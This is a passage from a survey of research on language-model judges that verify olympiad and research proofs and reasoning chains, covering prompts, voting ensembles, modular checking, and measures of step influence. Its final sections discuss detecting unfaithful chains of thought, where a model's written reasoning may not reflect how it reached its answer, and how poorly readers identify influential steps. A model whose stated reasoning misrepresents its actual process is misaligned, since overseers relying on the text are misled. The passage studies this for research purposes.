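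Mahdavi and colleagues, however, found that a reference proof or rubric made little difference when judges only had to say whether a proof was right. The two results are compatible because a marking scheme shows how many points each piece of progress earns. A judge needs that information to decide whether an incomplete proof earns 2 points or 4, but not to decide that the proof is wrong. Ma and colleagues also found that o3 matched the experts' marks less well when given a different marking scheme from theirs. Some of the benefit of a marking scheme must therefore come from learning the experts' conventions.

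### Six judges and three prompts

In April 2026, Naik and colleagues tested how much verdicts on the three collections depend on the model, the prompt and chance. Their judges were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at low and high reasoning effort, and four smaller open models: gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B. The judges had no reference solutions, as would be the case for a new problem. Each judged every proof three times with each of three prompts:

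- The IMOBench prompt gives few instructions beyond asking whether the solution is logically sound and reaches the right answer.
- The ProofBench7pt prompt uses a grading rubric.
- The GIMO prompt demands a strict check of every step.

Balanced accuracy, averaged over the collections and prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. The smaller models were mainly too lenient. Their catch rates were on average 13.3 percentage points lower than those of the frontier models, while average false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points.

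The choice of prompt could matter more than the choice of model. The strict GIMO prompt lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high effort by 27.3 points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. The strict prompt probably didn't make GPT-5.2 catch fewer errors. If it didn't, the share of sound proofs accepted fell by at least 54.6 points, so GPT-5.2 rejected more than half of them. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge checking one step at a time may object to an apparent problem that the proof's overall structure resolves.

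The same GIMO prompt helped a weaker judge. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ProofArena, taking a majority vote over five runs. With a general prompt, the model accepted nearly every sound proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were sound. With the GIMO prompt, that figure rose to 58%, and the model still accepted 87% of the sound proofs. Ma and colleagues saw a similar pattern in marks out of 7, where strict instructions brought Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini closer to the experts but made o3 less accurate. Strict instructions help when a judge is too lenient but otherwise make it less accurate, so comparing judges under a single prompt can favour whichever judge the prompt happens to suit.

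These prompts set different standards, so a change in a judge's verdict is partly justified. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on general tasks, not proofs, and reworded requests without changing their meaning. It compared each judge's agreement with itself across wordings to its agreement across repeats of the same request. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks.

#### Asking the same question three times

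Naik and colleagues measured self-consistency as the share of proofs that a model judged the same way all three times it was given the same prompt. The small models were up to 25 points less self-consistent than the frontier models. Higher reasoning effort made every model they compared more self-consistent.

With its best prompt, Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict all three times on 76.8% of the ProofBench proofs. Some of those verdicts could have matched by chance, since even three coin tosses match a quarter of the time. Qwen's verdict must therefore have been open to chance on at least 31% of the proofs (the 23.2% with mixed verdicts ÷ 0.75). A developer who ran it once could not tell which ones.

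### Two ways of passing a flawed proof

Naik and colleagues read the explanations that judges gave when they accepted flawed proofs. They found two common failures in all the models and illustrated both with gpt-oss-120B.

Sometimes the judge repeats the flawed argument as if it were checking it. In the first example, a proof combined inequalities in an invalid way, and the judge repeated the step and approved it. A simple error of this kind would be to conclude from a > b and c > d that a − c > b − d, which fails for 3 > 2 and 5 > 1 because −2 is not greater than 1. The judge caught the error in the original proof when a different prompt made it identify each claim, list the premises behind it and check whether the claim followed.

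The other failure is gap-filling. In the second example, the proof's case analysis was incomplete, and the judge invented the missing justification instead of objecting.

A prompt called Proof Repair uses this habit by casting the judge as an editor who must work out what would have to change to make the proof correct. If the proof needs a concrete repair, the judge must mark it as incorrect, so any missing argument the judge has to supply now counts against the proof. With this prompt, gpt-oss-120B identified the incomplete case analysis.

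Naik and colleagues describe the prompt as rejecting proofs that need non-trivial repairs, but its printed wording makes no exception for trivial ones. A judge that followed it literally would reject the earlier proof that x² ≥ x for whole numbers, even though the proof's only gap is a routine omission. Used alone, the prompt could reduce the number of flawed proofs accepted but cause sound ones to be rejected.

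### Twelve calls and a vote

Proof Repair came from an automated search. Naik and colleagues took 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, 140 of them flawed, and had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each flawed proof using the correct solution and rubric. They then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write and refine prompts for gpt-oss-120B until at least one prompt exposed the described error in nearly every flawed proof.

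The resulting 12 prompts together exposed all but three of the 140 errors, but some of them also rejected many sound proofs, up to 37.3%. A second search therefore looked for a combination with high balanced accuracy. The final version works as follows:

1. Ask the judge five separate times to estimate the proof's mark out of 7 and to accept the proof only if it deserves a 7.
2. Ask it once with each of seven specialised prompts. One looks for the first wrong step, one compares what the proof shows with what the problem asks, and one checks the conditions of every theorem used. The others sort doubtful claims into fatal and minor, search sceptically for real flaws, or apply standards for particular topics.
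3. Accept the proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts accept it.

Five objections are therefore enough to reject a proof. If all five general verdicts are against it, the proof is rejected even if all seven specialised verdicts are in favour. If all five general verdicts are in favour, at least three of the specialised verdicts must be too for the proof to be accepted.

On ProofBench, this ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, which is higher than the frontier models scored with their ordinary prompts. Its self-consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The other small models also improved, although Naik and colleagues had tuned the prompts only on gpt-oss-120B. On IMO-GradingBench, the ensemble raised the catch rate and lowered the false alarm rate, so it did more than make the judges stricter.

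Two controls show that the variety of prompts matters. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt and running it once worked about as well as the ordinary prompt. Running the best single prompt 12 times also did worse than the ensemble, even though Naik and colleagues chose the most favourable voting threshold after seeing the results. This fits the earlier finding that majority votes on step labels barely helped.

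Varying the prompts can also raise self-consistency without making the judge any better at finding errors. If each of 12 identical calls has a two-thirds chance of accepting a proof, eight accept on average. That is the threshold, so the verdict often changes from one round to the next. If instead eight different prompts always accept the proof and four always reject it, the average is still eight, but the verdict never changes, whether or not it's correct. The gain in balanced accuracy is therefore better evidence of improvement than the gain in self-consistency.

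### Ability or the right question

Naik and colleagues conclude that small models already have most of the mathematical ability they need to check these proofs, but ordinary prompts don't reliably bring it out. The search gives this some support, since gpt-oss-120B, without retraining, found the described error in 137 of the 140 flawed proofs with at least one prompt.

But finding an error with at least one of 12 prompts is a generous test. The strictest single prompt found only 108, and using all 12 leaves the problem of deciding which objections are right. Naik and colleagues inspected only 15 of GPT-5 Mini's 140 error descriptions themselves. Qwen3.5-35B did much worse. With the same 12 prompts, it detected errors in only 90 of the 140 flawed proofs, and about 85% of those errors matched the descriptions, which leaves about 76 correct detections. It may need prompts written for it, or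 it may lack the ability to find the rest.

Whether small models can replace frontier ones also depends on the use. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120B with the ensemble caught 86% of the flawed proofs, while GPT-5.2 at high effort caught 95%. If 950 of 1,000 candidate proofs were flawed, the ensemble would pass about 133 of them and GPT-5.2 about 48. This difference would matter to someone who has to read every accepted proof. However, GPT-5.2 would also reject more of the valid proofs, because its false alarm rate was higher than the ensemble's 14%.

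#### What the tuning leaves untested

The prompt searches and all the tests used olympiad proofs. Naik and colleagues tuned the prompts on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench and then picked the best version using 400 more, so their results on that collection partly reflect this tuning. ProofBench and ProofArena are fairer tests, but all three collections include problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and models wrote nearly all the proofs.

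One of the specialised prompts tells the judge to be lenient about the details of geometry calculations and strict about number theory. That may be sensible for these collections but harmful for others. Nobody has shown that the ensemble works on research mathematics or on long thinking traces.

Tuning might also teach a judge the graders' conventions without making it better at mathematics. After Mahdavi and colleagues trained a judge on human verdicts, its performance on ProofArena improved greatly and the choice of prompt mattered much less. But when it judged solutions to problems with numerical answers, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%. They suspect that the judge mainly learned to spot poor presentation, such as missing justifications. Naik and colleagues' ensemble still helped when they counted a 6 as correct, so its gains don't depend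 entirely on one marking convention. Testing the ensemble on problems with numerical answers would give more evidence of whether it judges the mathematics better.

### Newer judges and the limits of voting

Grayzel ran newer judges on IMO-GradingBench and, unlike Naik and colleagues, gave them a reference solution. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human verdict 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. A judge that rejected every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time. gpt-oss-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs at about a hundredth of Claude's cost. Grayzel suggests that a judge with a reference solution has less to work out for itself, which would explain why the gap between cheap and expensive judges disappeared.

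Three cheap judges then marked all 1,000 proofs. The last three columns follow from Grayzel's published precision and recall.

| Judge (2026) | Accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 90% | 19% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 84.2% | 82% | 11% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 72% | 5% | 84% |
| Majority of the three | 86.3% | 84% | 9% | 87% |
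| Pass only if all three pass | 87.9% | 93% | 22% | 85% |

The judges differ more in strictness than in balanced accuracy. Requiring all three to pass a proof mainly increases both the number of flawed proofs caught and the number of valid proofs rejected. The ranking of individual judges also changes between collections of proofs, so one collection isn't enough to choose a judge. On ProofBench, Gemma-4-31B agreed best with the experts and DeepSeek-V4-Flash worst, the reverse of their order by accuracy here.

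Voting can't correct an error that every judge misses. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that gpt-oss models had written for the two hardest USAMO 2025 problems they tried. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven of them, so its accuracy was 85% even though every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five runs fixed this.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a similar failure in a system that earned 30 of 42 points at the 2026 Olympiad. A panel of model judges had approved its submissions and a separate jury of models had also graded them, but the official human graders found an error that both groups had missed. The report attributes this to a blind spot that the models shared, not to random variation.

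In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a model repeatedly to argue for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair each argument is. Their method makes more calls for marks whose arguments have rated well or that it has tried least. They report that it matched expert marks more closely than the grader Ma and colleagues built from several runs of o3.

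They also compared 20 models with people on 48 solutions to six problems, with errors planted in the solutions. Two human graders gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.76. No model agreed that well with the human marks, though the test was small.

On more advanced mathematics, a model can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs. The figure fell to 55.1% when its explanation and the location of the error also had to match the experts' notes, so about a quarter of its correct rejections failed the stricter test. Acceptances are uncertain too. In *LemmaBench* (2026), human experts confirmed between 67% and 83% of the proofs of research-level lemmas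 that a model judge had accepted.

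## Splitting a proof into parts and checking each one

The judges that Naik and colleagues tested read the whole proof on every call, whatever the prompt. Barkallah and colleagues instead have a model rewrite the proof as a set of short modules, which a judge then checks separately. They call the rewriting pseudo-formalization because it follows the structure of a machine-checked proof but keeps ordinary mathematical language. This means it also works in areas of research that no formal library covers yet.

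Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. A module may use the conclusions of other modules, as long as no two modules end up relying on each other. The earlier faulty proof that x² ≥ x for every real number x would become three modules:

| Module | Premise | Conclusion | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x ≥ 1 | x² ≥ x | Multiply both sides of x ≥ 1 by x |
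| B | x ≤ 0 | x² ≥ x | x² ≥ 0 ≥ x |
| C | x is any real number | x² ≥ x | Follows from A and B |

When the judge checks module C, it takes A and B as proved, so it only has to decide whether every real number is either at least 1 or at most 0. The numbers between 0 and 1 are now easy to notice, but the original proof skipped them with the words "so the claim holds for every x".

### From the original proof to a verdict

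The full method has five stages, and one model carries out all of them:

1. **Translation.** The model rewrites the proof as modules, with instructions not to add arguments, fix mistakes or strengthen any claim.
2. **Faithfulness check.** The model compares the modules with the original and lists any differences in meaning. If it finds some, it rewrites the proof again. For competition proofs it gets three attempts, and the process continues even if the third still has problems.
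3. **Block checking.** The judge sees one module, the assumptions that apply to it and the statements it relies on. It decides whether the argument establishes the conclusion. If it objects, it also classifies the fault as a gap that needs a substantial new argument, an acceptable omission, or a slip that is easy to repair.
4. **Calibration.** The model compares the objections with the original proof, discards those that the rewriting caused or that don't matter, and gives a final verdict.
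5. **Repetition.** The whole process runs several times, and a single objection that survives calibration in any run is enough to reject the proof.

Calibration also has to handle steps that build on an earlier mistake, such as adding 5 euros for delivery to a wrong discounted price. A module with such a step passes because the judge treats the wrong price as proved. On Hard2Verify, the model therefore has to mark the step as faulty when it converts the objections into verdicts on the original steps.

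Barkallah and colleagues illustrate the method with a solution to problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution first shows that a set S can't contain both a number d and −d. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That claim is stronger, since a set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first condition but not the second. The judge that checked the lemma's module had the proved statement next to the argument that misquoted it, and it rejected the lemma.

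The method should therefore help with both logical validity and completeness. An argument that needs an unstated premise is easier to spot when the available premises are listed beside it. Each check also requires little reading. Barkallah and colleagues prove that if the modules are short and not deeply nested, the amount of text needed for one check doesn't grow with the length of the proof. They don't prove that this makes a judge more accurate, but they expect it to, because other researchers have found that models do worse as their input gets longer. If they are right, the method should help more with long papers than with short competition solutions.

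### Results on competition proofs and research papers

Barkallah and colleagues compared the module method with a direct judge on Hard2Verify's 200 competition solutions. The direct judge read the whole solution and gave a verdict on each step. Both methods used GPT-5.4 mini and pooled eight runs. Both caught about 90% of the faulty steps, but the module method wrongly flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof. It also caught more of the flawed proofs, though its rejections were not consistently more reliable than the direct judge's.

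A harder test used 100 mathematics papers from arXiv whose authors had later corrected an error. The judge read the uncorrected version of each paper. In their notes, the authors identified 109 errors, which vary greatly in importance. One author wrote that a calculation in a lemma had been wrong but the main results were unchanged. Another wrote that the proof of a lemma was incorrect and that nobody knew whether the main result was true.

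The module method caught more of these errors than the direct judge and reported fewer errors that the authors' notes didn't mention. Its advantage in catching errors was larger here than on Hard2Verify, which fits the idea that it helps most with long texts. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors. On a subset of 35 papers, the module method also beat the direct judge with both a smaller and a larger version of GPT-5.4.

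A judge received credit for catching an error if it named the right theorem or any passage within that theorem's proof, so it could get credit for flagging the wrong line. This leniency probably doesn't explain the module method's lead, because the lead grew when Barkallah and colleagues required the judge to name the theorem itself.

Both methods also reported several errors per paper that were not in the authors' notes. Some of these may be real, since authors list only the errors they know about and choose to disclose. The false alarm figures are therefore upper limits. A reader can use them to compare the two methods if both find similar numbers of real but unlisted errors, but not to estimate how often an objection is correct.

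### The First Proof submissions

Expert referees provide better labels. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested four AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. Two or three specialists reviewed each of the 39 solutions. They often found that a solution gave the routine parts in great detail but glossed over the hardest steps. Some justified a key claim with "standard arguments", and others cited papers that didn't contain the result.

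Barkallah and colleagues turned some of these reviews into a test. They excluded one system because its proofs contained so many errors, and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed. That left 13 proofs that every referee thought needed major revisions and three that every referee considered essentially flawless. GPT-5.5 condensed the referees' reports into a list of 24 errors. A judge got credit for an objection only if it gave both the right location and the right reason.

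The judge in this test was GPT-5.5, which used web search to check whether cited results matched their use in the proof. Before checking the argument, it checked whether the solution addressed the problem as posed. Without this check, a sound proof of a weaker theorem could pass every module.

In a single run, the module method caught 66% of the errors and the direct judge caught 54%. About 77% of the module method's objections and about 76% of the direct judge's matched an error on the list. More runs raised the module method's catch rate to 71% but hardly changed the direct judge's, which suggests that the direct judge kept missing the same errors.

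These results are encouraging but tentative. In a single run, the two methods differ by about three caught errors (16 of 24 compared with 13). GPT-5.5 also decided which objections matched the errors the referees had found. When Barkallah and colleagues checked eight of the matches it had accepted for the module method, they disagreed with two, so the catch rates are probably somewhat too high. Three flawless proofs are far too few to estimate how often either method rejects a correct proof.

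### Which parts of the method matter

To see what each stage contributes, Barkallah and colleagues removed or replaced stages and ran the Hard2Verify test again.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No faithfulness check | Slightly worse than the full method, and about a quarter cheaper |
| Modules written, but judged together in one call | Better than the direct judge, worse than the full method |
| No calibration (every objection to a module accepted) | Worse than the direct judge |
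| No modules; each original step judged separately with the whole solution in view | More cautious; needed six runs to catch as many faulty steps as the direct judge caught in one |
| No modules; each original step judged without the rest of the solution | Worse than the version above, with fewer catches and less reliable objections |

Asking about one step at a time is not enough. The solutions averaged about nine original steps and ten modules, so the step-by-step versions used about as many checks as the modular one but did much worse. Rewriting the solutions into modules seems to help, since it improved the verdicts even when a judge read all the modules at once. But the version in which the judge saw only one step was at a disadvantage, because the judge couldn't tell whether that step inherited an earlier mistake.

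Calibration matters because each extra check is another chance for a false alarm, and some objections will concern flaws that the rewriting introduced.

Nie and colleagues also separate finding possible errors from deciding whether they are serious. Their method has the model focus on smaller and smaller parts of a solution while always showing it the whole solution. A second stage then assesses each proposed error. With gpt-oss-120B and a false alarm rate of at most 5%, the method caught 58% of invalid solutions to research-level problems, compared with 36% for a vote among ordinary judges. They found the model was much better at assessing a specific objection than at deciding whether a whole solution was valid, which could be why calibration helps so much.

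### Rejecting a proof after one objection

Barkallah and colleagues reject a proof after a single objection, a rule they take from *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Extra runs catch more errors, as with pooled verdicts on single steps.

However, false alarms also accumulate across runs. If each run wrongly rejects a sound proof with probability f and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs rejects it is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

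| Runs | f = 2% | f = 5% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 10% | 19% |
| 4 | 8% | 19% | 34% |
| 8 | 15% | 34% | 57% |
| 16 | 28% | 56% | 81% |

A judge tends to object to the same things each time, so repeated checks add fewer false alarms, and catch fewer additional flawed proofs, than independent checks would. Huang and colleagues tested a version in which GPT-5-mini checked the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, for up to seven checks. On the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, the false alarm rate rose from 8.3% with one check to 15.0%, whereas seven independent checks would have raised it to about 45%. The share of flawed proofs caught rose from about 66% to 82%, but independent checks would have caught almost all of them.

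Checking smaller parts was also more efficient than repeatedly checking the whole proof. On a subset of 300 proofs, twelve checks of the whole proof raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 from 78 to 87. Checking the whole proof, its halves and its quarters raised it from 78 to 85 with about a fifth of the computation.

Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct objections. Huang and colleagues reviewed 50 cases in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini rejected a proof that human graders had given full marks. They concluded that 27 of the objections identified critical errors the graders had missed, 15 concerned minor errors, and only 8 were nonsense. They judged 18 of 20 objections from the much smaller Qwen3-30B to be nonsense. The reviewers had a stake in their method's success and read the judge's objection before deciding, so independent experts might uphold fewer objections.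 But if the reviewers are even roughly right, the published false alarm rates for strong judges are considerably too high, and the rule rejects fewer valid proofs than it seems to.

### Silent repairs and higher costs

As with translation into Lean, the translator could silently repair a flawed proof. If a proof that n² + n is always even omits the case where n is odd, the model might add that case while rewriting, and every module would then pass. Barkallah and colleagues tell the model not to do this, but the faithfulness check relies on the same model to detect its own additions.

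In the Hard2Verify and arXiv tests, calibration is another safeguard, because the model rereads the original and can report errors that the module checks missed. In the First Proof test, calibration covered only objections that the judge had already raised, so it would miss an error that the translator had repaired. That test relied instead on a stricter check of each module and another check of the rewritten proof as a whole. Removing the faithfulness check made little difference on Hard2Verify, but this doesn't show that silent repairs are rare, because calibration may have caught them or the faithfulness check may have missed them.

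The method also costs much more than a direct judge. Eight runs cost about $1.32 on a Hard2Verify solution, compared with $0.15 for the direct judge, and $7.72 on an arXiv paper, compared with $0.76. Both amounts are still far less than the cost of hours of expert labelling.

Barkallah and colleagues argue that spending the same money on more direct checks wouldn't give the same improvement as the module method. One run of the module method on Hard2Verify costs about as much as eight or nine direct checks. Running more direct checks catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, and the module method balanced the two better. In the First Proof test, more direct checks caught hardly any additional errors.

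### Linking each step to its premises

An earlier, simpler method keeps the chain's original wording. Mukherjee and colleagues have a model list which earlier steps each step depends on, and call the result a premise-augmented chain. A judge checks each step's calculations separately, then checks whether the step is consistent with its listed premises, without seeing the other steps. Finally, an ordinary program follows the links and marks any otherwise sound step that depends on a faulty one as an accumulation error.

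They tested this on school and competition mathematics. GPT-4o's average accuracy at labelling the steps of grade-school solutions rose from 69% when it saw all the earlier steps to 80% when it saw only the premises. On competition problems, its accuracy rose from 67% to 76%. The next table shows where the improvement came from in grade-school solutions with wrong answers.

| Steps labelled correctly | Llama-3.1-70B, all earlier steps | Llama-3.1-70B, premises only | GPT-4o, all earlier steps | GPT-4o, premises only |
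|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | 97% | 89% | 96% | 94% |
| Steps wrong in themselves | 61% | 75% | 48% | 55% |
| Accumulation errors | 12% | 58% | 13% | 45% |

The largest gain was on accumulation errors, and much of it probably came from the program's bookkeeping rather than better judgement by the model. The judges also got better at identifying steps that were wrong in themselves, but they rejected sound steps more often, and this was especially true of Llama. This is possibly because the model sometimes omits a premise from the list, which can make a valid step look unsupported. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Mukherjee and colleagues checked 71 samples by hand and found problems with five of the error labels.

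Because this method only links existing steps, it can't silently repair the argument as a translator can, but it also leaves vague steps vague. If a solution never specifies exactly what an earlier step proved, linking to that step won't clarify it, whereas a module must include an explicit conclusion.

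## Whether a judge can tell which steps the answer depended on

Linking each step to its premises shows which steps a conclusion logically needs, but not which steps changed the model's answer. The latter is the sense of "causal" that matters to a developer who reads chains to find out why a model answered as it did. Some invented probabilities for the lamp problem show how the two can differ. Each is the chance that the model ends with the answer it eventually gave.

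| Step | Valid? | Final answer | Chance before the step | Chance after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two lamps cost 2 × 50 = 100 euros" | Yes | 85 | 99% | 99% |
| "A 20% discount takes 20 euros off any price" | No | 85 | 99% | 99% |
| "20% of 100 is 25" | No | 80 | 1% | 95% |
| "The discount doesn't apply to delivery" | Yes | 85 | 60% | 98% |

The chain needs the total of 100 euros, but writing it down didn't change the model's chance of reaching 85, because the model would otherwise have written another sentence that served the same purpose. The wrong percentage is invalid, yet it is the reason the model answered 80. A judge of validity should therefore reject the false rule and the wrong percentage, while a judge of influence should pick out the wrong percentage and the remark about delivery.

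### Measuring influence by rerunning the model

Du and colleagues cut a model's chain off just before a step, let the model continue 50 times, and count how often it arrives at its original answer. They then do the same with the step included. The influence of the step is the difference between the two probabilities:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the problem plus the chain so far, and a is the step. V(s) is the probability of the original answer before the step, and Q(s, a) is the probability after it. Researchers in reinforcement learning call A the advantage.

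The two similar self-checks mentioned earlier came from one chain about a geometry problem. The first raised the possibility of an error in setting up the problem, and its A was zero. The second checked the coordinates of one point and found a wrong sign, and its A was about 0.42 (94% − 52%).

With only fifty continuations per estimate, chance alone typically moves the difference between two estimates by about 10 percentage points when the true probability is around one half. Du and colleagues therefore look for stretches of the chain where the probability stays level, pool the continuations within each stretch, and test whether the level jumps from one stretch to the next. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it moved the probability by more than 10 points. When they repeated the analysis with half of the continuations, 97% to 99% of the steps identified as consequential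 also passed on the other half.

The labels are more repeatable than complete. Du and colleagues dropped about a quarter of the probability jumps that were large enough to count, because they couldn't attribute them to a single step. When the probability rises gradually over several steps, the method often attributes the rise to just one of them.

#### Why a small effect doesn't make a step dispensable

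A compares the step with what the model would usually have written at that point, which may well be the same step. Suppose a model writes a certain step 95% of the time, and always reaches its answer with that step and never without it. Then V is 0.95 and Q is 1, so A is only 0.05, too small to count as consequential.

Du and colleagues prove that the effect of writing the step instead of something else is A ÷ (1 − π), where π is the probability that the model writes that step. In this example the effect is 0.05 ÷ 0.05 = 1, the largest possible. They didn't measure this effect, because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps are the same.

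Du and colleagues counted the chains in which the right answer was more likely than not from the first step to the last. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share was 24% without thinking and 61% with it. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins, but this conclusion needs similar care because every rerun lets the model write out its reasoning. A high starting probability shows that the model will reliably reason its way to the answer, not that it already has the answer. Testing whether it already has the answer would require making it answer at once.

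#### Influential sentences that assert nothing

Bogdan and Macar used a similar resampling method in *Thought Anchors* (2025). They asked a 14-billion-parameter model how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has in base 2. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In its thirteenth sentence, the model suggested converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually led it to find the error. When the researchers had it write something else at that point, it usually answered wrong.

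The thirteenth sentence is only a proposal, so a judge of validity has nothing to check in it. Bogdan and Macar found that sentences about planning or doubt generally had more influence than calculations, although calculations were the most common type. They also warn that someone who simply reads a chain will often miss the sentences that mattered most.

### How judges did at finding consequential steps

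Du and colleagues then tested whether a judge could find these steps from the text. The judge received the question, the reference answer, the whole chain and one step from it. It had to estimate, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much the step changed the probability of the final answer. Because the chain included the text after the step, the judge could have detected that the second self-check uncovered a wrong sign and the first uncovered nothing.

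The main test used reasoning chains that Qwen3-1.7B wrote in non-thinking mode for school and competition mathematics. Only about 2% of the steps were consequential, so a judge that called every step unimportant would have been about 98% accurate. Du and colleagues therefore ranked the steps by the size of the judge's estimates. The score is roughly the result of going down the list, calculating at each consequential step the share of steps so far that are consequential, and averaging those shares.

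| How the steps were ranked | Chains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | All | about 0.02 |
| Best prompted judge (Qwen3.6-27B, 2026) | All | 0.065 |
| Trained critics | With right answers | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Trained critics | With wrong answers | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| By a separate set of reruns | All | about 0.6 |

The last row is the noise ceiling. Even a ranking based on fresh measurements can't score 1, because the labels are estimates. The best prompted judge scored about three times as high as chance but one ninth as high as the ceiling.

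All the prompted judges were Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about frontier judges. Scores rose with size, from 0.021 for the smallest judge to 0.065 for the best, and a much stronger judge might do considerably better. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Du and colleagues asked for the probability before and after each step and took the difference, judges of every size did no better than chance.

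The critics in the table are the same Qwen models after training on measured probabilities from other chains. They are therefore process reward models of the kind that score a step by the chance of reaching an answer. In chains with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the ceiling of about 61%. In chains with right answers, only 8% to 16% were, against a ceiling of 72%.

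Du and colleagues acknowledge that wrong answers may give the critics an easy clue. When the model answered incorrectly without thinking, it often seemed to invent the answer at the end, so the step that stated the answer was often consequential. A critic can learn to flag such steps without understanding the rest of the chain. In successful chains, the consequential steps include the moments when the model discovered how to solve the problem, which someone studying its reasoning would most want to find.

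Larger critics did hardly better than small ones, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that the text contains little usable information about which steps influenced the answer. A shortage of examples could also explain it, because the data contained so few consequential steps that the critics had at most about 2,000 to learn from.

### What people pick out when they read a chain

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave a related task to 80 people with university degrees. Each participant answered 50 questions about chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for grade-school problems. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences as candidates. Participants had to choose the candidate whose removal would make the model write a different sentence in place of the target, and they could see how the new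 sentence would begin.

Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Voting didn't help much. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time. Neither a technical background nor experience with AI made a clear difference.

In one question, the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The candidates included a sentence that gave the length of a sprint and the remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The correct choice was the remark, though most readers would expect the sentence about length to matter. Without the remark, the model began to say what it should find first.

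The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Levy and colleagues measured influence on a later sentence in the chain, not on the final answer. The models solved all of these problems, so removing a filler phrase, as in this example, probably changed only the order of the statements. In another question, the target was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", and without the influential sentence the model instead began to multiply 16 by 0.25. That counted as a different sentence, although the calculation is equivalent.

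The researchers also had the model always choose its most probable next word, so a tiny shift between two nearly equal options could change the whole sentence. Readers evidently can't predict such changes. They might be better at identifying which steps an answer depended on, but a test of that would have to ask the same kind of question and measure changes in the final answer.

### Labels that come from the text itself

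*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether judges can tell if a chain reflects how the model reached its answer. Two experts labelled 1,183 chains by four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and marked 389 as unfaithful. On the logic and mathematics questions, a judge that rated the whole chain for faithfulness agreed with the experts with a kappa between 0.30 and 0.67, depending on the question set and which model had written the chains. A judge that looked for errors in individual steps did worse, with a kappa between 0.17 and 0.48. Searching for errors is a poor test of faithfulness because a chain can contain errors and still accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

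These scores look far better than those in Du and colleagues' test, but the labels measure something else. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so the experts looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, such as an unexplained reversal or an explanation that favours one option. For a chain about which ethnic group loves dancing, the recorded reason was "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". The experts had no way to check whether these judgements were right.

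About a quarter of the unfaithful chains skipped a step, the most common sign of unfaithfulness. A skipped step makes the chain incomplete, but the model can still have relied on every step it wrote.

Shen and colleagues also tested methods that alter the chain, for instance by adding mistakes or removing steps, and then check whether the answer changes. These agreed with the experts less than the judges did, mostly with a kappa below 0.3. The paper concludes that judges detect unfaithfulness better, but the judge had an advantage because it read the same text as the experts and its prompt described much the same signs. The interference tests are crude, but they measure an effect on the model's answer, so where they disagree with the experts, the experts' labels may be wrong. Shen and colleagues plan to check whether the signs match the model's actual decision process. Until someone does,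 the benchmark is best read as a test of whether judges and people notice the same suspicious features.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses a model's internal computations to detect unfaithful reasoning, but evaluates its detector against the same labels. A high score would therefore still mean agreement with people who had only read the chain.

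### Reading importance from a model's activations

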